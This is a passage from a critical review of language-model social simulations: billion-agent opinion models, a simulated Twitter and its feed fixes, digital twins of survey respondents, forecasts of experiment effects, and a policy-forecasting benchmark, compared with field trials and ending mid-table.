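Guan and colleagues began with 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's backgrounds and beliefs. For each statement, they prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 400,000 times. Each prompt described two people and their opinions, and Gemini returned the opinion the second person would hold after hearing from the first. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate these answers, a technique called distillation.

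Even the small model would be slow for a billion agents, so they calculated its answers in advance and stored them in a table. The billion agents share 10,000 profiles, so about 100,000 agents have each profile. The speaker and the listener can each have any of these profiles and one of three opinions (agree, neutral or disagree), which makes 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million combinations. During the simulation, the program looks up the answer in the table.

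The network had 200 million well-connected influencers and 800 million followers, who started with random opinions. When half the influencers agreed that AI would cause mass unemployment and the rest were neutral, followers moved towards agreement. When half disagreed and the rest were neutral, followers moved towards neutrality instead of disagreement.

Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to the population's tendency to believe the statement. But the rules for changing an opinion came from Gemini's answers, so the tendency may be Gemini's rather than that of the people in the survey, and simulating a billion agents can't show which.

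Repeated runs gave nearly identical results. Across five runs with the statement that the Earth is flat, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its average. The choice of language and model mattered far more. For a statement about short videos and attention spans, listeners changed their opinions in 30% of conversations in Chinese and 25% in French. When Guan and colleagues tried five kinds of small model on the unemployment statement, the share of conversations that changed an opinion differed from Gemini's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. They conclude that researchers should compare languages and models and treat the results as hypotheses to test on real people.

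### Why a larger crowd can be more confidently wrong

A simulation's error has two parts. Random noise comes from chance differences between agents and shrinks as their number grows. Bias is an error that the agents share, for example because the same language model makes all their decisions. If the agents decide independently,

typical error² = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

where n is the number of agents and p is the probability that each one says yes.

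If 55% of real people would support a policy, but each language-model agent has a 60% chance of supporting it, the bias is 5 percentage points.

| Agents | Range of results in 95% of runs | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 59.9% to 60.1% | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 59.997% to 60.003% | 5.0 |

The range includes the true figure with 100 agents but not with 10,000, and adding more agents after that only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Light Society's trust experiments may be an example. Younger agents entrusted more money to strangers than older ones, and this gap became clearer as the population grew. Guan and colleagues suggest that large simulations can uncover social patterns this way, but the clearer gap could equally be a more precise measurement of how the language model portrays young and old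 people.

Large populations leave room for rare kinds of people and prevent an epidemic from depending on a few chance meetings. But they can't correct a bias that all the agents share, and feedback may make it worse. In the Bass model with 1,000 customers and a word-of-mouth strength of 0.4, 284 people owned the product after eight years. If agreeable agents raised that strength to 0.5, 377 people would own it, so a parameter that is a quarter too high would give about a third too many owners.

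Finding such a bias requires data on real people, but not necessarily much. In the policy example, a random survey of 1,000 people would usually put support between 52% and 58%, which is enough to show that the billion agents' estimate is wrong.

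## Simulated fixes for social media

Reformers have proposed many ways to make social media less divisive, but outsiders can rarely test them on a real platform. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small imitation of Twitter, filled it with language-model agents and tried six of these proposals. None solved the problem. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but, in a side effect Forrester would have recognised, also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

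### A platform with 500 users

Larooij and Törnberg based each user on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), a later study of the same platform, includes a sample persona. She is 32, married and from California, with a graduate degree. The prompt describes her as a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. The loves and hates come from questions that asked respondents to rate groups and politicians from 0 to 100, with 90 or more counted as love and 10 or less as hate. The language model also wrote a short public biography for each user.

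A run has 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picks a random user, who either comments on a news headline or reposts one of the ten posts in the feed. After a repost, the user sees the author's biography and follower count and decides whether to follow. Five of the ten posts come from accounts the user already follows. The other five come from strangers, and strangers' posts with many reposts are more likely to appear.

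The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Three familiar problems appeared in them.

The first was segregation by party, which Larooij and Törnberg measured with the E-I index:

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / (all these ties)

The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party, and 0 if half of the ties are between parties. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines.

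Attention was also concentrated. A tenth of the users had 75–80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everything is shared equally and 1 if one user or post has it all, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The repost figure partly reflects how few reposts there were. There were only 1.1 per post, and distributing them at random would give a coefficient of about 0.5.

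Finally, users with more extreme party loyalties had slightly more influence, an effect that the sociologist Chris Bail calls the "social media prism". The correlation between extremity and followers was 0.11, so extremity accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg explain all three problems with a reinforcing loop. Users repost what provokes a reaction, and a repost puts the author in front of new readers. Some of those readers follow the author, see later posts and repost some of them. If people react most strongly to partisan posts and prefer authors from their own side, the loop also produces segregation and favours extreme voices.

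Half of every feed in the basic platform favours popular posts, so their claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. The chronological version, which removes this preference, is a better test of the claim. In that version, segregation did not fall and the advantage of extreme users grew, so neither seems to need an algorithm that rewards popularity. But the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so the ranking caused much of the concentration of followers.

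### Six changes to the feed

The first four changes in the table affect only the five posts from strangers. Hiding counts or biographies changes what users know when they choose whom to follow. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Change | Followers of the most popular user | Reposts of the most popular post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – |
| Show posts in chronological order | 56 | 57 | Segregation no lower; extreme users gain influence |
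| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect on segregation or extreme users' influence |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | Extreme users lose influence; slightly less segregation; slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More reposting and following; little change in the network |
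| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that a chronological feed may help extreme users because their posts stand out more among ordinary ones. The correlation between partisanship and followers could also rise because follower counts vary less. Suppose half of the users are strongly partisan and have four more followers on average than the rest. If follower counts have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 0.1. If a chronological feed makes attention more equal and halves the standard deviation to 10, the correlation doubles to 0.2, even though partisans still have only four extra followers. The study's most surprising result could therefore be partly a side effect of spreading attention more equally. Reporting the average number of followers of extreme and moderate users would settle the question.

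A bridging algorithm, which favours empathetic and well-reasoned posts, weakened the link between extremity and influence more than any other fix. It also raised the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 13% of ties crossed party lines instead of 8%. However, one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also scored −0.74, and five runs are too few to be confident about a difference of that size. One drawback of the algorithm was that it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

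Showing users more posts from the other party made little difference, because they kept engaging with their own side. But in AgentSociety, opposing messages made every agent become more moderate or switch sides. The two designs differ in many ways, but a reformer would draw contradictory conclusions from them.

Larooij and Törnberg call their results upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a commercial platform would accept. That holds only if the agents respond as people do. Larooij and Törnberg also ran the basic platform with Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same broad patterns, but they did not test the six changes with those models. Each run took several hours, which limited how many settings they could try. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about interventions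 need the strictest checks, since readers may take them for predictions.

Larooij and Törnberg, who have also reviewed the field's validation problems, set out to build a minimal platform that reproduces known patterns, not a realistic copy of Twitter. They write that their findings are not "definitive conclusions, but … a starting-point for further inquiry". Their discussion goes further and suggests that the faults may lie in the basic architecture of social media.

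### What the personas had already decided

Michailidis and colleagues tested a different explanation by keeping the platform fixed and deleting lines from the personas. They ran each version ten times, with 500 users and 5,000 steps per run. With the full personas, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party. Deleting the loves and hates made little difference. Deleting the statement of party membership as well had the largest effect. When they also deleted the user's past vote, the share of cross-party ties approached the 21.5% found among US legislators on Twitter. The agents' prompts still gave them political views, with lines such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal".

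The pattern was similar across four language models and both feeds. So the near-total segregation that Larooij and Törnberg attributed to social media's architecture depended heavily on a few sentences in the prompt. The prompt reminds the model of its party every time it chooses a post, while a real Democrat may think about her party only at elections.

This also helps explain why some of the fixes failed. An agent told in its prompt that it hates the other side's leader is unlikely to warm to that side after seeing more of its posts. When Michailidis and colleagues deleted the partisan lines only from the public biographies, the network hardly changed, which fits the weak effect of hiding biographies altogether. The agents were following their own instructions more than reacting to each other's profiles.

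No version of the personas, including the milder ones, matched all the real data. Full personas exaggerated the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the loves and hates corrected this but left the agents far too reluctant to follow opponents. Personas mild enough to produce realistic follow rates made the gap in feelings too small. A modeller who checked only one measure could therefore have declared any of several versions valid.

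### Trials on real feeds

The largest trial of a chronological feed took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the normal feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their feelings towards the other party did not detectably change.

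Other trials from the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, also left attitudes unchanged. One reduced content from like-minded sources. Another, summarised in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reduced reshared posts. The reshare trial is especially relevant because reposting drives the loop Larooij and Törnberg describe.

In both the simulation and the field trials, simple changes to the feed did not fix social media's problems. But the simulation measures who follows and reposts whom, while the trials mainly measured opinions. The simulated users' opinions cannot change because their personas are fixed. The simulation also could not have found the Meta trial's clearest effect, a drop in time spent, because simulated users keep taking their turns no matter how dull the feed becomes.

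The trials also changed the feeds of people who had spent years choosing whom to follow, while everyone around them kept the normal algorithm. In the simulation, all 500 users have the new feed from the start. In system dynamics terms, the accounts a person follows are a stock, and a new feed changes only the flow into it, so a platform that had always been chronological might have a very different network from one that switched last month.

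An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows how much this can matter. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed increased their engagement and made their opinions on current issues more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off for people already using it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility between parties.

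The asymmetry probably comes partly from the stock of followed accounts. The algorithm led its new users to follow more conservative activists, while people whose algorithm Gauthier and colleagues switched off kept following the same accounts. If the new users had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than users who had been randomly assigned to stay on it. Differences between the users may also contribute, because people who were on the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it and may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

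This is evidence for one link in the simulated loop, because it shows that a feed can change whom people follow and that the change outlasts the feed. The simulated result that a chronological feed is less dominated by popular posts also matches data from X, where posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

The field evidence gives less support to the idea that removing the algorithm helps extreme voices. X's algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared the posts of 436 German politicians with X's default feed and found that the feed over-represented parties at both ends of the political spectrum. Neither study measured the correlation that rose in the simulation, so they don't contradict it directly. But the simulated algorithm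 uses only how often users have reposted something, so a warning about removing it may not apply to X's.

The bridging algorithm has the most encouraging parallel in a field experiment. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy warmed people's feelings towards that party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by a similar amount. Selecting posts by their content therefore affected partisanship in both the simulation and the field. However, the simulation promoted good posts while the experiment moved hostile ones, and nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

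In a newer simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets and tried to interest them in reliable news. Adding two news posts raised news's share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which adding news had also worked on people, and found that the effects were similar in size after adjusting for the amount of news added.

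Placing the two added posts at or near the top of the feed raised the share to 40.8%. The human study did not test placement, so its agreement with the simulation about adding news doesn't validate this result. People do pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt. The effect could partly reflect how GPT-4o-mini handles a long list.

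### Would a simpler model have found the same loop?

For the concentration of attention, almost certainly. Network scientists have long used a rule called preferential attachment, which Larooij and Törnberg themselves cite. In one version, the probability that the next new follower chooses account i is

P_i = (k_i + 1) / Σ_j (k_j + 1)

where k_i is the number of followers the account already has. An account with 99 followers is then 100 times as likely to gain the next one as an account with none, and a few accounts pull far ahead. A feed that favours popular posts has much the same effect, so it is no surprise that removing the preference makes attention more equal.

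A modeller could reproduce segregation with only two more numbers. Suppose the parties are the same size and users see equal numbers of posts from each. If users follow an author from their own party with a probability of 80% and one from the other party with a probability of 7%, the E-I index is (7 − 80) / (7 + 80), or −0.84. To reproduce the prism, the modeller could make partisan posts slightly more likely to be reposted.

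This modeller, though, would have put the answer in by hand. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the loop would have been hard to capture without language models because it combines the structure of a network with people's reactions to what they read. The language model supplied those reactions without anyone setting the 80% or the 7%. But Michailidis and colleagues' deletions show that the supposedly emergent preference came largely from sentences that gave the agents' party. Larooij and Törnberg did not report a rule-based version for comparison, so the study can't show how much the language model added to the basic loop.

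Rule-based models can also produce counterintuitive results about social media, and their results are easier to explain. In *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, Törnberg (2025) adapted Schelling's model of housing to online groups. Each of 100 agents has one of two opinions and belongs to one of 20 groups. An agent compares its opinion with those of ten randomly chosen members of its group and moves to another group if too few agree.

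In an evenly mixed group, the chance that none of the ten agrees is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, and the chance that at most one agrees is 11 times as high, or about 1.1%. The groups stay mixed if agents leave only when nobody agrees with them, but if agents also leave when just one member agrees, departures become frequent enough to tip the groups into almost complete segregation. An algorithm that shows people more like-minded members could keep a group mixed, because fewer people would feel isolated and leave. Törnberg does not expect this to happen on platforms such as X, where unfollowing someone doesn't make that person's other followers more likely to leave.

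*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) offers a more direct comparison for a follower network. Its model has six parameters, uses no language model, and was fitted to Italian political retweets from 2018 to 2022. The simulated monthly values for engagement, diversity of attention and segregation correlated with the real ones at 0.86, 0.85 and 0.61. In this model a chronological feed made attention more diverse, as in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, but it also reduced segregation in every month.

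The results probably differ because the two models remove different algorithms. Pisani and colleagues' algorithm shows people what similar users have retweeted, which pushes like-minded people together, so removing it lets them see a wider range of sources. Larooij and Törnberg's algorithm shows popular posts from strangers without personalising them to the reader, so removing it could do little to break up an echo chamber. Italian data cannot settle which result would hold on an American platform, and Pisani and colleagues did not test their chronological feed on real users either. But the assumption behind their result is explicit in their model, so a platform could check whether it fits its own algorithm.

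The language model is more useful for testing changes that depend on the meaning of a post. An equation could have predicted most of the chronological feed's effect on the distribution of followers, but it could not have generated the sentences that a bridging algorithm has to score. A rule-based modeller would have to guess how empathetic each post is and how much readers care. Hiding biographies is likewise a meaningful test only if agents can read them.

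## Digital twins of real people

The personas on Larooij and Törnberg's platform were only a few lines long, and deleting some of those lines changed the results. A modeller could instead base each agent on much more data about one real person. Researchers call such an agent a digital twin. The modeller could then ask the twin and the person the same questions and compare their answers.

The best-known digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 1,052 American adults. Joon Sung Park also led the work on Smallville. The first version of the paper had a different title and used GPT-4o, which is now old. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures below come from that revision unless stated otherwise.

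### A two-hour interview

In the summer of 2024, each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from an existing research project. The script begins with the participant's life story and moves on to topics such as family, work, arrests and current affairs. GPT-4o decided when to ask a follow-up question and when to move on. Transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

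The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To create a twin, the program puts the person's entire interview transcript into the prompt, with an instruction to imitate that person and up to four questions. The transcript fits into one prompt, so a twin doesn't need Smallville's system for retrieving memories. Park and colleagues also tried prompts with only demographic facts, with only the person's answers to other survey questions, and with both those answers and the transcript.

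To keep the answers out of the prompts, they withheld the questions they were testing and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. Even so, the interviews directly give the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to reasonably infer it for another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

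Most of the agents' accuracy seems to come from a few such facts. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### What "85% accurate" means

The 2024 version became famous for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a normalised score, which compares a twin's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, instead presents it as an 85% similarity between the twins' answers and the people's.

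Two weeks later, the participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the questions. A twin based on the interview matched 69.4% of their original answers, so its normalised score is 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%.

This adjustment is reasonable, because nobody can expect a twin to predict answers that people change from one week to the next. But it also makes weak predictions look good. Guessing the most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, a normalised score of 75%. The last column of the table avoids this by scoring that guess as 0% and the person's own consistency as 100%.

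| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised score | Progress from the most common answer to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

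The interview therefore helps a great deal. Demographic facts barely help, which is a problem for the many simulations whose personas consist of an age, a job and a home town.

A normalised score of 100% isn't an upper limit either. Suppose people give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If asked twice, they would give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a twin that always gave their usual answer would be right 90% of the time, for a normalised score of 110% (0.90 / 0.82).

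### Choices and averages

The interviews did not help with the economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gives an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins chose the most profitable option more often than people did. A simulated economy consists largely of decisions about money, so accurate survey answers would not be enough to validate one.

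Park and colleagues also measured several ways in which the twins as a group differed from the participants.

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Typical error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
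| Size of experimental effects, relative to real participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The richer prompts roughly halved each distortion. But the twins' attitudes still followed ideology much more closely than real people's do, so a social network filled with these twins would probably be too polarized from the start.

Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did about as well on the survey as the best twins, reaching 72.6% against 72.8%. The trees predict a person's answer by sorting people according to their other answers, but they must first be trained on other participants' answers to the same question. The twins don't need this data, so their advantage is on questions that nobody has answered yet.

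### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested that advantage in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, and *Science News* covered it that September in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

Its twins came from a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Twin-2K-500*. In a first test on questions held back from that dataset, the twins had a normalised score of 88%. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. Altogether 1,784 took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes.

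Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
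| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 is very low. If answers follow a bell curve, using the twins to guess which of two people gave the higher answer would give the right result about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The averages were also inaccurate. They were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues consider roughly the error of a survey of ten people. The twins' answers varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the language model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they imitated.

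Park and colleagues got much better results partly because they tested the twins on more familiar kinds of questions. A person's answers to some questions in a social survey help a lot in predicting their answers to the rest.

They also calculated some correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, rather than comparing many people on one question. If most people score high on agreeableness and low on anxiety, twins that all had this average profile would correlate highly with almost every individual, yet would not show how any two people differed. In the revised figures for personality, twins with only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73, but their typical error was the same as from assigning everyone the average personality.

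The choice of language model may matter too. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the best correlation they got in any setting, including those with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.23. Newer models might do better, but not necessarily in every respect. Park and colleagues found that, with demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o kept more of the variety in people's answers than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

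The digital twins in the Columbia study were more comfortable with technology than the people they represented. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and considered online targeting less intrusive. A simulation of AI's influence on society that used such twins could therefore understate how much people would resist handing decisions to machines.

The other error looks like leakage. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins did so in a classic experiment but not in a new one. A researcher who had run only the classic experiment would have concluded that the twins respond to defaults as people do.

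More information about a person may not be enough for a model to predict their answers in new situations. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model inferred their current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy, but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6% accuracy. The people's own answers were 85.7% consistent after two weeks. One model's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interviews got longer.

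The models had most difficulty predicting whether a person would change position at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, although when it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right in 89% of cases. Policy simulations depend on this kind of prediction because they are meant to predict what people will do after their circumstances change.

Simulated survey samples that are not twins of particular people have similar faults. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that they exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In an extreme case, Yang Li and colleagues' simulation of Chinese households, everyone aged 65 or over refused the same two offers.

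Repeating a simulation won't expose such faults. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research group's blog, describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers ran in three weekly waves with real and simulated respondents. The simulated samples became better at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones.

### Predicting the effect of an experiment

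Governments and companies often need to know only how much a leaflet or a payment will change people's average behavior. Language models have predicted these average effects much better than they have predicted what a particular person will do.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as various Americans in each group, then calculated the treatment effect the same way.

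The predicted effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gave a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. To test for leakage, the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high, so recall of published results can't explain it.

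However, correlation ignores the size of an effect. If three leaflets raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a health department that needs an increase of at least 3 points would wrongly accept the second leaflet, which raises vaccination by only 2. The example is realistic because GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley.

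The exaggeration varies, so halving every prediction would not fix it. It was far greater in Park and colleagues' five experiments, where even the best twins overestimated effects by a factor of 4.9. Part of the cause is that the twins' answers vary less than real people's. Park and colleagues measured effects relative to the spread of answers, so the same change looks larger when the spread is smaller. But a spread 0.87 times that of real people would inflate an effect by only about 15%, so the twins probably also overreacted to the experiments.

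Predictions also get worse when the effect of one influence depends on another, as it often does in simulated societies. For example, a leaflet might work on people who trust their doctor but backfire on those who don't. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of such interactions.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) has the strictest control for leakage. It uses forecasts of 889 treatment effects from 39 papers, and all the results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The best model had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations and clearly beat both a forecast of no effect and a forecast of the average effect in the other papers.

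This is good evidence that language models can predict results rather than just recall them. Small errors still matter, since many real effects are also small. The effect of X's algorithm on people's opinions, for example, was 0.12 standard deviations. The average error, 0.093, was higher than the median, which means some forecasts were far off. Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly from the research plan, without simulating any people, so their success doesn't show that a simulated population adds anything.

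Results are weaker for online security and privacy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, gave 12 models 30 tests based on published human studies. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer models were not reliably better.

The scores for behaviour are hard to interpret, because the formula gives larger effects higher scores, whether or not they are accurate. If a casual website leads 70% of simulated people to reveal something and a formal one leads 50% to do so, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is 54, even if the ratio among real people was also 1.4. A score above 95, which some prompts achieved, requires a ratio of more than 60.

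### From individual answers to a society

In these tests, one twin's answer doesn't affect another's. In a society, one person's choice changes the circumstances in which others choose, so a small error in simulating individuals can lead to a large error in simulating the society.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the classic example in 1978. It was about a riot, but it also works for a new product. Suppose 100 customers differ in how many owners they need to see before they buy. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The first customer buys, then the second, then the third, until all 100 own the product. Now suppose 99 of their twins are perfect, but the second customer's twin waits for two owners instead of one. The first twin buys the product and nobody follows, so the simulation predicts one sale instead of 100.

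A loss of variety can be just as damaging. If the twins had the right average but 13% less spread, like Park and colleagues' best twins on the social survey, their requirements would range from about 6 to 93 owners. Nobody would buy first, so there would be no sales. The example is deliberately fragile because every sale depends on one particular person. Real markets are usually less sensitive, but a modeller can't judge a simulation's sensitivity from the accuracy of its individual agents.

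The rules of interaction also matter. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four simulated buyers and four sellers trade the same goods under five sets of rules. The buyers valued the goods at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The total gain is largest, at 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, when the three buyers with the highest valuations trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs.

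When a central program collected all the offers and matched them, the agents achieved 88.6% of the maximum possible gain from trade. When the program paired buyers and sellers at random and gave each pair one chance to agree, they achieved 56.4%. Some of that loss comes from the random pairing rather than the agents' judgement, since random pairing would achieve only about 84% of the maximum on average even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one. The rest comes from pairs who could have gained from a trade but whose offers did not overlap.

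The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers named the prices and 14% when buyers did. The ranking of the language models also changed with the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a perfect score with central matching but only 35% in a market where agents arrived one at a time and could accept or add to the standing offers.

Chupilkin's results show that testing agents under one set of rules is not enough to predict what they will do under another. A good matching system can also compensate for poor individual decisions, so an accurate total does not always require accurate agents. Chupilkin did not compare the simulated markets with human ones, so the results don't show which is realistic.

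None of the twin studies above let the twins interact freely and then compared the outcome with what their human counterparts did together. Researchers could feasibly do this by running one of Chupilkin's markets with a few hundred real participants, running it again with their twins, and then changing the rules for both.

### Twins for sale

Companies already sell simulated people. Park and two fellow researchers, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. They disclose this in their paper and note that they designed the study and collected its data before founding the company. According to Huxiu, investors value Simile at $2 billion, and it has built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to study how to get people to take their medicines as prescribed.

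Aaru, a company valued at almost $1 billion, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data instead of long interviews. Huxiu reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in one day, with closely matching results. The match would be impressive if EY's results were not yet public, but otherwise it could be partly because the data behind the simulation already included them.

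Aaru also wrongly forecast the result of the 2024 US presidential election. One close election is weak evidence about a method's general accuracy, and conventional forecasters can miss close elections too, but an election does provide a clear result to check a forecast against. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes between forecasting something that people will later count, such as votes, and measuring something much less definite, such as how people would vote today. Many commercial simulations are closer to the second. If a company uses twins to decide which of two medicine reminders to send and never tests the other one on real customers, it won't find out whether the twins were right.

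## Policy forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters can check policy forecasts, like election forecasts, against what happened. HUD paid for such a check of Forrester's city model in the 1970s but never got one that satisfied it. Researchers have only recently begun to score language-model simulations against the outcomes of real policies.

### Rebuilding the actors around a bill

The most detailed attempt is *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,233 laws, bills and other rules related to AI. It builds each agent's profile from public documents dated no later than the policy, whereas in most simulations the researchers make up the descriptions. A legislator's profile comes from votes and sponsored bills, and a company's from financial filings and lobbying disclosures. For the 2022 US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, the agents include foreign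 manufacturers and governments that the rule never mentions.

The system has to predict whether a policy will be adopted, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. The test policies date from 2024 or later.

Le and colleagues score the adoption forecasts by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted policies and the accuracy on failed ones. A forecaster that always predicts failure therefore scores 0.50, however many policies fail.

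| Basis for the forecast | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.50 |
| Where the policy was proposed, and nothing else | 0.86 |
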